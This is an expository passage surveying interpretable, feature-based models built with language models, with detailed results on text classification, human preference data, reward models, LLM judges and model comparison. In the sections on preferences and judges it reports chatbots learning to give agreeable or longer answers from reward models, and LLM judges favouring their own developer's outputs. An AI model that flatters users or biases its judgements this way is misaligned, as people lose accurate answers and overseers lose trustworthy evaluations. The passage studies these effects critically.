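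### Evolving a list of features

Butler and colleagues take the opposite approach, with only ten features and a search that keeps revising them. Claude Haiku 4.5 first reads a description of the task, the labels and some labelled examples, and writes an initial list. Each round then has three steps:

1. Haiku marks the features on the 400 training items, and a program measures how well a logistic regression on the marks predicts labels it was not fitted to, by five-fold cross-validation.
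2. The program calculates each feature's weight, how often the feature is true in each class, and how much accuracy changes without it. It also collects misclassified items and the pairs of classes that the model confuses most.
3. Haiku reads these results, keeps the most important features and replaces the others. The new list survives only if its cross-validated accuracy beats the best so far.

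In the emotion task, exclamation marks appeared in several classes and so separated them poorly. The search replaced that feature with one about concrete threats, which indicates anger more clearly.

Butler and colleagues ran 15 rounds on each of three tasks. Their word-count baseline, TF-IDF, gives less weight to words that appear in many texts.

| Task | Word counts | First list of features | Evolved features | Haiku answering directly |
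|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 4 topics | 80.0% | 82.7% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Online comments, 7 emotions | 31.3% | 34.7% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk, 2 classes | 62.3% | 65.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |
| Average | 57.9% | 60.9% | 63.8% | 59.7% |

On the news stories, using ten features scores about eight points lower than asking for the topic directly, and barely higher than using word counts. The evolved features do best on the other two tasks, but the comparison with Haiku is uneven because the regression was trained on 400 labelled items, while Haiku was given none when it answered directly. A comparison with a model given some labelled examples would be fairer.

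The margins are also uncertain. Each figure is an average over three test sets of about 100 items, and chance can move the accuracy on 100 items by four or five points. The test sets came from new random splits of the data. If these were splits of the same 500 items, most test items had already been used to guide the search, which would favour the evolved features.

The credit-risk task is an odd one for a language model because the items are numbers from credit reports written out as text. Most of the evolved features are thresholds, such as a revolving debt burden above 40, and some combine two conditions. A loan officer can check them against the report, and an applicant can dispute them. Butler and colleagues didn't test a regression or a small decision tree on the original numbers, which would be just as easy to check and would need no language model.

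Haiku's direct answers on this task were seriously biased, labelling 81% of applicants risky when only half were. Anyone can find this bias by counting a model's predictions by class, even if the model is a black box, though Butler and colleagues present finding it as an advantage of readable features. Readable features do help explain a particular decision when someone questions it.

### Adding readable features to a table

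Barlier and Skrlj (2026), in *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, studied three prediction problems that combine text with ordinary columns of data: whether a Kickstarter project reaches its funding goal, whether readers find an Amazon book review helpful, and whether a Stack Overflow question is high quality. Each dataset has 60,000 to 80,000 rows.

In each round, GPT-5.4 generates about 90 candidate features, and the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano assigns each row a value for each one. Each feature has several possible values, such as whether a review is mainly about ideas, events in the story, the physical book or something else. The program then selects up to ten features one at a time, adding the one that most improves the predictions.

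Between rounds, GPT-5.4 is given pairs that the statistical model ranked in the wrong order. In one illustration, the statistical model gives a failed project called "Revolutionary concept changes everything" a 62% chance of success and a successful one about a herb garden a 35% chance. GPT-5.4 is asked for a feature that would separate them.

The table gives the AUC, the share of such pairs that each model ranks correctly.

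| Features | Kickstarter | Amazon | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary columns only | 0.744 | 0.761 | 0.854 |
| With word counts | 0.753 | 0.825 | 0.947 |
| With embeddings | 0.757 | 0.820 | 0.951 |
| With ten readable features | 0.764 | 0.837 | 0.932 |
| With readable features and embeddings | 0.768 | 0.848 | 0.961 |
| With all three | 0.769 | 0.851 | 0.970 |

Ten readable features did better than both alternatives on Kickstarter titles and book reviews, but worse than both on Stack Overflow, where the texts contain code and error messages. Stronger embeddings might change this ranking, because the ones tested came from a small model and Barlier and Skrlj compressed them to 50 numbers. The search also chose its features using the same kind of cross-validated score that the table reports, and the paper describes no separate test set. This gives the readable features an advantage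 that is probably small with this many rows, but their lead on Kickstarter is also small.

Barlier and Skrlj conclude that the three kinds of text feature carry different information and that combining all three beats any subset. They don't report results for word counts and embeddings together without the ten readable features, so the table can't show how much those features add to that pair.

Showing the model its mistakes mainly made the search faster. Without this feedback, the search ended with slightly smaller gains after 15 rounds, and the guided search matched those gains after 4 rounds on Kickstarter, 3 on Amazon and 9 on Stack Overflow.

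The final predictor is less readable than its features. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, so no single weight shows what a feature does. Barlier and Skrlj instead use SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features. By this measure, the specificity of a Kickstarter title's main noun matters 25 times as much as the project's funding goal. Yet all ten text features together raised the AUC by only 0.02. SHAP measures how strongly a model relies on a feature, which can differ greatly from how much accuracy would fall without it.

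Small gains can still be valuable. When the method went into two live advertising systems, a standard measure of predictive quality rose by less than 0.3% in offline tests, but revenue rose by 6.6% in one live experiment. The systems also took 30% to 50% longer to respond.

### Where the accuracy goes

Some of the accuracy loss comes from the evaluator. Ludan and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge the same concepts as GPT-4. The median agreement for a concept was 89% on restaurant reviews but only 55% on fake news, one of the tasks where the readable model lost the most accuracy. GPT-4's responses included claims, for example, that it could fact-check a text without any outside source. A better evaluator, or a predicate that asks only about what is in the text, can recover this accuracy without making the model harder to read.

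Some features can be evaluated without a language model. *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026) uses 128 regular expressions, which are patterns that a program matches against the text, to decide which language model should answer a query. Their accuracy was comparable to neural embeddings on four benchmarks. A program applies each pattern exactly as written, but 128 are a lot to read, and many concepts can't be expressed as regular expressions.

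Accuracy also suffers when the proposer never suggests a feature that matters. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) examines this with an artificial robot-classification task in which the discovered concepts omit an important one, the shape of the feet. Even when the experimenters corrected every listed concept perfectly, none of the concept-based models outperformed an ordinary neural network. The remedy that keeps the model readable is to find the missing concept. Some search methods use their own errors to look for it. The method in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Bhan, Choho and colleagues, keeps adding important concepts until the list is as complete as it can make it, though the list may never be entirely complete. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) points out that useful concepts for text depend on the task and the context, which makes them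 hard to list in advance.

A yes-or-no answer also loses information about degree. Suppose the anger in a shop's messages is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the chance of a refund request rises in a straight line with it. The predicate "is angry", true above 5, keeps 75% of the variation in that chance that the exact score would explain. More generally, dividing the scale into k equal bands keeps

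1 − 1/k²

of the variation. Three predicates, such as "is at least slightly annoyed", "is clearly angry" and "is furious", make four bands and keep 94%, if the evaluator can apply them consistently. The categories of Barlier and Skrlj serve the same purpose.

Using yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities can lose very little accuracy when a model has many features. Benara and colleagues trained a small network to answer their 674 questions, and switching from its yes-or-no answers to its probabilities raised the average correlation only from 0.111 to 0.113. Butler and colleagues have just ten features for seven emotions, and they say yes-or-no answers are a bottleneck for such fine distinctions.

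The weighted sum also limits accuracy, because it gives each predicate the same effect regardless of the values of the others. Ludan and colleagues suggest that this hurts accuracy on fake news, where the truth of a claim can depend on when it was made. Imagine news stories about a museum that closed last year. Half say that it is open and half say that it is closed, and half of each kind date from before the closure. The accurate stories are the older ones that say "open" and the newer ones that say "closed".

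With the predicates "says the museum is open" and "dates from before the closure", no choice of weights classifies more than three quarters of the stories correctly. The best-fitting logistic regression gives both predicates a weight of zero, because neither is informative alone. Adding the predicate "says the museum is open and dates from before the closure" makes a perfect score possible, and the model is still readable by anyone. The combined credit-risk conditions work the same way. Boosted trees can find such combinations by themselves, but nobody can follow their whole calculation.

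Some of the signal may have no short description. On Stack Overflow, adding embeddings to the ten readable features raised the AUC from 0.932 to 0.961, so the model misranked about 43% fewer pairs. Part of that gain might come from features that a longer search would have found and named. The rest could come from the combined effect of many small writing habits, which no sentence describes well.

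Adding embeddings recovers this accuracy, whatever its source, but makes the model much less readable. The model then represents each text with ten named features and 50 unnamed numbers. The named features also become harder to interpret, because the embeddings may carry the same information. A small weight could mean that a feature doesn't matter or that the embeddings already capture it.

Unnamed information doesn't always help, either. One of the models in the robot experiment gives each concept a vector, which can hold more than the concept's name implies. Its vectors encoded the missing foot shape, but the model made little use of it. If an application needs an unnamed part, the analyst can fit the named features first, fix their weights and then measure how much the unnamed part adds, so that readers can see how much of the prediction the named features account for.

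### When explanation is the aim

Zhong and colleagues applied their classifier to the cognitive science question of what makes an image memorable. They used LaMem, a collection of images with scores for how well people remember having seen them, and counted an image as memorable if its score was above the median. The model had six predicates. GPT-4o proposed them, and GPT-4o-mini judged from captions whether each one applied to an image.

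The learned predicate "portrays a sense of tranquility" was associated with less memorable images, and "highlights specific emotions or expressions" with more memorable ones. Both results agree with an earlier analysis done by hand. This is encouraging, but GPT-4o's training data may have included descriptions of that research. A predicate that contradicted the earlier analysis would have been a stronger test of discovery.

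Zhong and colleagues report no accuracy for this model. They wanted to know which features matter, and a feature can matter without predicting much. Suppose a predicate is true of 20% of images, and 60% of those are memorable. Since half of all images are memorable, 47.5% of the rest must be. With thousands of images, that difference is almost certainly real, but a classifier that used only this predicate would be right 54% of the time.

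A model that works from captions can't use image details they leave out, but this limit can be useful when readability matters. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) trains a text classifier on captions alone, so the image can affect a prediction only through words that a person can read.

Researchers have good reason to judge readable models by their accuracy, because anyone can measure it on held-out data without knowing the true explanation. A plausible list of sentences that predicts badly may describe only a small part of what is going on. For a lender, accuracy also matters in its own right, because a decision can be clearly explained and still be wrong.

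Zhong and colleagues also have a good argument, because accuracy doesn't distinguish a true explanation from a convenient substitute. On the Reddit debates, features suggested without looking at the data did almost as well as features discovered in it. Arnaudo and colleagues could see which features a method had missed in the cover letters only because they had planted them there.

A gap in accuracy is useful evidence for both tests, although they measure different things. A complete list of the true features, judged correctly and combined in the right way, should predict about as well as any other model of the same texts. A large gap therefore means that features are missing, misjudged or combined in the wrong way. If the gap is small, the named features carry most of the available signal, but other predicates might carry it just as well.

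## Explaining what people prefer

Chatbot developers ask people to read a prompt and two responses, A and B, and pick the better one. They use large numbers of these choices, called preference data, to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which responses people will choose. They then train the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model doesn't show why people chose as they did. If people tended to pick longer answers, or answers that agreed with them, the chatbot can learn to give such answers without anyone intending it.

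A regression on readable features can show which properties of a response are correlated with people choosing it. It is the logistic regression described at the start, except that each feature describes a difference between two responses.

### A regression on differences

For a predicate such as "uses bullet points", the difference d(A) − d(B) is 1 if the predicate is true only of A, −1 if it is true only of B, and 0 if it is true of both or neither. Write z₁, z₂ and so on for the differences on each feature, and ℓ for A's word count minus B's. The model is

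P(A wins) = σ( α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + γℓ ).

The intercept α should be close to zero if the response labeled A is chosen at random. The model is equivalent to giving each response a score, which is a weighted sum of its features, and making the probability that one response is preferred depend only on the difference between the two scores. This is called the Bradley–Terry model. Reward models usually rest on the same assumption, but they compute the score with a neural network instead of a weighted sum.

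Analysts often rescale each difference to have a standard deviation of 1. If a feature then has a coefficient of 0.4, having one standard deviation more of it multiplies A's odds of winning by e^0.4, or about 1.49. This raises a 50% chance of winning to about 60% (odds of 1 to 1.49), but an 80% chance to only about 86% (odds of 4 to 5.97).

The length term matters because longer responses often win. Suppose people choose the longer response 60% of the time and don't care about headings, but the response with headings is longer in 80% of pairs. The response with headings then wins 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of the time, and a regression without the length term would give headings a positive weight. Including the length term removes this false effect, but it can also remove part of a real one. If people like detail, and detail takes more words, the regression will attribute some of the effect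 of detail to length.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) adapted HypotheSAEs to preference data. They distinguish measurable preferences, which are the features on which the two responses in a pair differ, from expressed preferences, which are the features that predict the annotators' choices. If both responses in every pair are equally polite, the choices can't show whether people care about politeness. A developer can check which preferences a dataset can measure before paying annotators to choose.

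Two of their datasets show why this is worth doing. The annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses with diverse values, which differ more in content, such as whether they discuss social justice or give practical steps. We would therefore learn more about which values people prefer from Community Alignment, no matter how many choices PRISM contained.

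### Numerical features with sentences attached

The method subtracts B's embedding from A's and trains a sparse autoencoder on the results. The autoencoder has 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair. A positive activation means that A has more of the feature than B, and a negative one means the reverse. Movva and colleagues allowed negative activations because an autoencoder without them tended to learn every concept twice, once for each direction.

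As in HypotheSAEs, a language model suggests several descriptions of each feature, and the method keeps the one with the highest fidelity. To measure fidelity, a second model judges which response in each of 300 pairs fits the description better, and the method computes the correlation between these judgements and the feature's activations. It drops features whose correlation is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features in a dataset remain.

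This filter can pass descriptions that match their features only weakly. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and a description with that correlation accounts for only 3% of the variation in its feature. The average correlation, including the features that failed, was 0.33. The regression uses the activations, so its weights belong to the numerical features, and the descriptions are labels that may fit loosely. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and advise analysts to read pairs with a range of activations before relying on a description.

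The main measure of effect size is also easy to misread. For each feature, it is response A's predicted win rate when A has more of the feature minus A's predicted win rate when response B has more, holding length constant. On LMArena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, the figure for refusing a request is −31 points. Since the order of the responses is random, the two win rates should add up to 100%, so a response that refuses wins about 34.5% of the time against one that doesn't, which is 15.5 points below an even chance rather than 31.

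### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, where correctness alone might determine the choice. For five of the datasets, they compared the 32 activations with the full embeddings and with a reward model fine-tuned from a small Llama model. The table gives the AUC for predicting the choice.

| Dataset | 32 activations | Full embeddings | Reward model |
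|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 |

On average, the activations achieve 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but this ranges from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of choices about helpfulness and harmlessness. About 70% of the gap on HH-RLHF is between the embeddings and the reward model, so most of it doesn't come from the autoencoder. One likely reason is that the embeddings leave out the prompt and cover only the responses. When Movva and colleagues added terms that combine the prompt with the response, the embeddings' AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

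They also checked the features against explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices, which the method never used. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, a language model found that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the roughly four features active for that pair, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The high baseline shows that some features are broad, but the difference is far too large to be chance. Three outside researchers also rated the 47 features that best predicted choices, and found all 47 clear and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer.

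### When datasets disagree

Some preferences, such as those for direct answers and structured formatting, appear in most datasets. Many others depend on who was choosing and what they were asked to do.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points | 9% |
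| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 points | 10% |
| PRISM | has a neutral, formal tone | +9 points | 10% |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points | 45% |
| Community Alignment | emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 points | 13% |

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so similar rows may not describe exactly the same feature. To compare datasets directly, Movva and colleagues had a language model judge 10,000 pairs from each dataset against the same set of fairly general descriptions. In this test the description itself was the parameter, as in the models of Zhong and colleagues. The datasets still conflicted. For example, flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets for training, which could teach a chatbot an average that suits neither group, or cancel out strong but opposite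 preferences.

The refusals on LMArena are the most serious case. The pairs with the highest activations mostly contain one response that properly declines a toxic request and another that complies, and people voted overwhelmingly for the one that complies. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 most extreme pairs and trained a reward model on the result. This model's accuracy on the safety questions of a standard benchmark, where guessing would score 25%, was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for a model trained on the original choices. The paper reports this gain of 37 percentage points as a 37% improvement. Accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

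The repaired model still gets more than half of the safety questions wrong. Reversing the choices also replaces the voters' preferences with the developer's view of what they should prefer. Because the feature is readable, other people can see which votes the developer overruled and dispute those decisions.

Annotators within one dataset disagree too. Movva and colleagues gave each annotator in Community Alignment a separate coefficient for each feature, drawn from a normal distribution. Annotators disagreed most over paragraphs and bullet points. The average coefficient for paragraphs was −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 between annotators, which implies that almost a fifth of them prefer paragraphs. Adjusting only this coefficient for each person, using 16 of their conversations, raised the AUC by about one point. A black-box model might gain more from personalisation, but a developer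 could not easily let it learn each user's formatting preferences without also letting it learn their politics.

### Preferences written as principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts with sentences, rather than starting with numbers and attaching sentences to them as *What's In My Human Feedback?* does. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, and a language model applies them to choose between responses. The inverse problem is to find a short list of principles that would lead a language model to make the choices already in a dataset.

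The algorithm shows a language model one pair of responses at a time, along with which one was preferred, and prompts it for principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles by their embeddings and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each principle to every pair and votes for the first response, the second or neither. The algorithm drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs or that don't help reproduce the choices. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and the top few become the constitution.

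A language model given no principles already agrees with most human choices, so Findeis and colleagues tested whether the constitution affects a model's choices by reversing every choice in a dataset, so that the worse response was always marked as preferred. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices when it picked the better response without a constitution, and with 66% when it followed a constitution learned from 65 other pairs. In a larger run with 324 test pairs, the figures were 34% and 61%. GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing even with the same constitution, so the result depends on the model as well as the principles.

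The constitution gives its principles no weights, so when one favours A and another favours B, the language model chooses between them in a way the reader can't see. Findeis and colleagues suggest fitting weights to the votes from the testing step, which are already the +1, 0 and −1 differences that a pairwise regression takes as input.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods, taking ten features from each on five datasets. In separate regressions that controlled for length, 43 of the 50 autoencoder features were significant, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. With both sets in the same regression, 34 autoencoder features and 21 principles were significant, so each method finds things that the other misses. The autoencoder features may have had an advantage because their activations are graded, while votes on the principles are not. The principles tended to be general, such as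 one favouring direct and specific answers, and they missed LMArena's preference for unsafe responses.

*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon et al., 2025) tests whether discovered features can replace ones that experts choose. GPT-4o compares each text with five others and proposes true-or-false features, and clustering removes duplicates. The method then builds a list one feature at a time. At each step, it gives a language model the features that are true of each text and adds the feature that most improves the model's ability to predict the text's words. The search uses only the responses that people preferred, not the ones they rejected.

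For the preference model, GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 10 on each feature, and a linear model predicted the choice from the ratings. The baseline was an earlier preference model with 14 features chosen by experts. The table gives accuracy on HH-RLHF and on a collection of Reddit replies.

| Features | HH-RLHF | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| 14 chosen by experts | 68.9% | 65.9% |
| 5 discovered | 63.6% | 61.9% |
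| 14 discovered | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| 50 discovered | 68.1% | 67.9% |

Fifty discovered features do about as well as the experts' 14, so automatic discovery saves the experts time but takes readers longer because they have more features to read. A search that included the rejected responses might need fewer features, because it could look for what distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones instead of what varies among the preferred ones.

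The HH-RLHF column is also relevant to the large gap that Movva and colleagues found on that dataset. Bravansky and colleagues used different pairs and a different measure, but an accuracy of 68% is much better than one would expect from a model with an AUC of 0.587. Choices in HH-RLHF therefore seem easier to predict from named features than the autoencoder results suggest, provided a capable language model scores the features. Some of the accuracy may come from GPT-4's overall judgment of which response is better, which could affect its rating on any feature that sounds like praise.

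### What language-model judges reward

Developers increasingly have a language model make the choices, since it is cheaper than paying people. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) applied the autoencoder method to such judges in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*. They had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose between the responses in 27,734 pairs from LMArena, PRISM and Community Alignment. Each judge agreed with the human choice about 70% of the time and with the other two judges about 82% of the time, so the judges share preferences that people don't.

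The descriptions of 18 of the 32 features passed the fidelity test. All three judges favoured responses with concrete structures and measurable processes, while people tended to prefer flexibility and accepting uncertainty. People also favoured responses that framed a situation as a chance for personal growth, instead of dwelling on emotions and empathy, by at least seven points more than the judges did. Responses that fulfil inappropriate or harmful requests had a win rate about six points lower with GPT-5.1 and Claude than with people. All three models are now about a year old, so newer judges may differ.

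The features can also help explain a known bias. GPT-5.1 preferred responses from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. Some of this apparent favouritism may be a preference for caution, because the feature for harmful requests was active in about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI response and people did not.

Disagreement was much greater on Reddit threads about legal and academic advice, where GPT-5.1 agreed with users only about 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. It preferred longer and more formal academic advice. On legal questions, it was less favourable than users to replies that pointed to outside resources or suggested lawsuits and surveillance equipment. An average agreement of 70% on general conversation would not reliably predict how such a judge behaves in a specialised field.

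Arnaudo and colleagues audit a judge using its written reasons instead of embeddings. Their choice model can break down the judge's overall preference into the features the judge mentions. This needs no autoencoder, but it assumes that the judge's written reasons are related to how it chose.

### Are preferences a weighted sum?

All these regressions assume that a feature has the same effect whatever the other features are. In Wedgwood and colleagues' tests, the readable features predicted the judges' choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66. Features taken from a neural network trained on the same choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, though at most six of those 32 features had a description that passed. They conclude that the relation between the responses and the choices is substantially nonlinear. Nonlinearity probably explains part of the gap, but another part comes from the inputs, because the network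 also received the prompt, while the autoencoder received only the difference between the responses.

The best direct evidence comes from *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026). It studies people, such as hotel guests and reviewers of scientific papers, who score something on several criteria and also give it an overall rating. The model assumes only that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the overall rating. A penalty pulls the model towards a weighted sum of the criterion scores, and cross-validation sets the penalty's strength.

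On 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference, cross-validation chose no pull, and the pure weighted sum had the highest error of any setting tried. An extra point on one criterion, such as presentation, added about 0.4 to the overall rating when the paper's other scores were 1 or 2 out of 4, and about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4.

On hotel ratings, the flexible model reduced prediction error by only 8–12%. Most of the error was noise, because guests who gave identical scores on the criteria gave different overall ratings. Kitch and Shah therefore measured the part of the error that some function of the criteria could have removed, which fell by 54–69%. A weighted sum may predict ratings adequately but still give a poor account of what guests value.

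They prove that the weights can even rank the criteria in the wrong order. Suppose a funder supports a research proposal only if it is both novel and feasible, so the two criteria matter equally. Of 1,000 proposals, 100 are both, 300 are only novel, 100 are only feasible and 500 are neither. An ordinary linear regression gives feasibility a weight of 0.47 and novelty a weight of 0.21. Feasibility looks more than twice as important because half of the feasible proposals are novel, while only a quarter of the novel ones are feasible.

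These data are scores on fixed criteria, not choices between chatbot responses. The same person also gives both the criterion scores and the overall rating, and may adjust one to fit the other. But *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) supports the same conclusion for chatbots. On HH-RLHF, ten language models trained to predict choices all had an AUC below 0.74. Giving them four readable signals (length, refusal, toxicity and the similarity of the response to the prompt) raised the best AUC to 0.84. The signals had little effect individually and more in combination.

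For chatbots, the most important interaction is probably between the response and the prompt. Suppose a refusal wins 80% of the time when the request is harmful and 20% of the time when it is harmless. If half the requests are harmful, a regression gives refusal a weight of zero, even though most of the choices depend on it. Two predicates, "refuses a harmful request" and "refuses a harmless request", would recover both effects and keep the model a weighted sum, as the combined predicate did for the news stories about the museum. The evaluator must read the prompt along with the response. The analyst also has to think of the combination, or have a proposer suggest it, since a linear regression won't reveal that it is missing.

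### Are the features reasons?

A feature can predict people's choices without being what they cared about. In Community Alignment, answers that mentioned sustainability won less often, apparently because they wandered off the subject. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability. Dislike of environmental advice seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Findeis and colleagues give the same warning about their principles, and add that several different constitutions may explain the same choices equally well.

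In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out that someone who picks one university over another has also chosen a class size, a curriculum and a name's place in the alphabet. The person knows that the alphabet didn't matter, but a standard preference model treats all the differences as equally plausible causes. The researchers therefore ask people why they made their choices.

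Their method has a language model write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condense the reasons into a short list of dimensions, such as emotional depth and suspense for films. The language model compares options on each dimension, a Bradley–Terry model turns the comparisons into scores, and a regression finds the direction in the embeddings that best predicts the scores. The dimensions are named before their directions are found, but the preference model again uses the numerical directions, with the names as labels.

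In two pre-registered studies, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films. Each person made 20 choices, and the model learned that person's weights on ten dimensions. Using these dimensions instead of ten random directions raised accuracy on held-out choices by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 points for films.

Some participants also saw what the model inferred from each choice, for example that they love suspense. One group could confirm or remove each inference. Another could change it on a five-step scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". The model averaged the edits into a list of stated weights, θ̄, and chose its final weights θ to minimise

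the misfit to the 20 choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

A larger μ keeps the final weights closer to what the person said. The table compares this model with one that used the same ten dimensions but ignored the edits.

| Choices | Kind of editing | Change in accuracy | Preference for the edited summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | Confirm or remove | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas | Change the level | +2.3 points | +0.64 |
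| Films | Confirm or remove | −0.7 points | +1.07 |
| Films | Change the level | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

The last column shows how much participants preferred the summary of their tastes that used the edits, with zero meaning no preference. Editing improved prediction in three of the four cases. If the dimensions had only happened to correlate with people's choices, participants' corrections should not have helped predict choices that the model hadn't seen.

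This doesn't show that the model's original inferences were right, because a person who changes "love" to "indifferent" gives the model new information, much as a few more choices would. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the edits helped most when the model had seen few choices, and that the advantage faded as choices accumulated. The third row also shows that people's approval of a summary doesn't prove it is more accurate. People clearly preferred the edited summaries of their taste in films, although those summaries predicted their choices no better. The match between features and annotators' explanations in Community Alignment isn't proof either, because people often can't say accurately why they chose something.

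A stronger test is to edit the response instead of the explanation. If people choose a response because it has bullet points, they should choose it less often when the same content is rewritten in paragraphs. This test is expensive with people but easy with a reward model. The system in *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes a reason why a reward model scored one response above another, edits the responses to test the reason in both directions, and has the same reward model score the new versions. Training on the results teaches the system to propose reasons that pass the test.

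A reward model learns from correlations, so a feature that only correlates with people's preferences can matter to a developer as much as one that is a reason for them. For example, a reward model trained on Community Alignment could give lower scores to advice about sustainability even when the user has asked for it, although the annotators may have had nothing against the subject.

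## Explaining how two language models differ

A preference regression predicts which of two responses people chose. If it instead predicts which model wrote each response, its weights describe how the models' behavior differs. An analyst can also use features of the user's query to predict which model's response people chose. The weights then show which kinds of queries each model handles better.

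| What the features describe | Outcome | What the weights describe |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between the responses | Which response people preferred | What people like |
| Differences between the responses | Which model wrote which response | How the models behave |
| The query | Whether a particular model won | Where that model does better |

Query features can't go into a regression on differences, because both responses answer the same query and the difference is always zero. The analyst instead picks one model, say Llama, and fits

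P(Llama wins) = σ( b + w₁d₁(q) + w₂d₂(q) + … ),

where q is the query. The intercept b gives Llama's chance of winning when none of the predicates is true. A negative weight means that Llama does worse on that kind of query than it otherwise would, though it may still win most of the time. If b is 0.5 and a predicate's weight is −0.3, for example, Llama's chance falls from 62% to 55%.

### VibeCheck

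Users often compare chatbots by feel. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) collected 40 public reports of such comparisons from sources that included YouTube reviews and Reddit threads. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, turned the habit into a procedure. A "vibe" is an axis on which two texts can differ, such as from formal to friendly. The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both models' responses, five at a time, and proposes axes. It then merges the similar ones.
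2. Two cheaper judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B, compare the responses on each axis. A pair scores 1 if the first model's response is higher on the axis, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the two are similar or the axis doesn't apply. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, and its score is 0 if its answer depends on the order. The final score is the judges' average, with halves rounded away from zero.
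3. The program drops axes on which the judges barely agree (a Cohen's kappa below 0.2, where 0 is chance agreement). It also drops axes with a separability below 0.05. Separability is the average score over all pairs, so if Llama is friendlier in 50 of 100 pairs and less friendly in 15, it is 0.35.
4. One logistic regression uses the scores to predict which model wrote which response, and another uses them to predict which response people preferred.
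5. GPT-4o reads pairs for which the first regression named the wrong model, and proposes axes that the list lacks. The search usually runs for three rounds.

The main test compared Llama-3-70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, using votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). On 839 held-out pairs, ten axes identified the model correctly 80% of the time and the preferred response 61% of the time. Llama was funnier, used more formatting and examples, and commented less on ethics, all of which were associated with winning votes. A word count supported another axis by showing that "I", "we" and "you" appeared three times as often in Llama's responses.

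For comparison, GPT-4o wrote a list of ten common axes without seeing any responses. These axes identified the right model only 72% of the time, but they also predicted 61% of preferences. Searching the data therefore helped tell the models apart but did little to explain the votes.

Dunlap and colleagues also checked whether VibeCheck finds the same differences as people do. In earlier research, 200 annotators compared people's and ChatGPT's answers to the same questions, which produced ten findings. VibeCheck matched eight of them, including that ChatGPT is more formal and expresses less emotion. It missed that ChatGPT may make up facts, and that ChatGPT keeps strictly to the question while people wander onto other subjects. Some of the matches are loose. For example, the annotators found ChatGPT's answers less biased and harmful, but the matching axis was about caution in giving advice.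 Three of the ten axes are also nearly the same, since they are all about ChatGPT's answers being longer and more thorough.

The missed finding about made-up facts points to a general weakness, since a proposer that lacks the relevant facts can't detect such differences. Dunlap and colleagues add that the judges are often wrong, that repeated runs can produce different axes, and that judges may favour their own outputs. Llama-3-70B was both a judge and one of the models compared.

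### Differences that users may not care about

A feature can identify a model without affecting which model people prefer. For example, one model might use the letter "e" slightly more often, which could help a classifier but would be unlikely to change anyone's vote.

An irrelevant feature is harder to recognise when one model is better for some other reason. Suppose model A wins 70% of the time because it makes fewer mistakes, and it also opens every response with a greeting, which model B never does. The greeting identifies A perfectly and predicts the winner 70% of the time, even if nobody cares about greetings. If both models greeted users some of the time, the analyst could add a variable for which model wrote the response, and the greeting's weight would fall to about zero. But because A always greets users and B never does, the analyst can't separate the greeting's effect on the votes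 from the effect of everything else about A.

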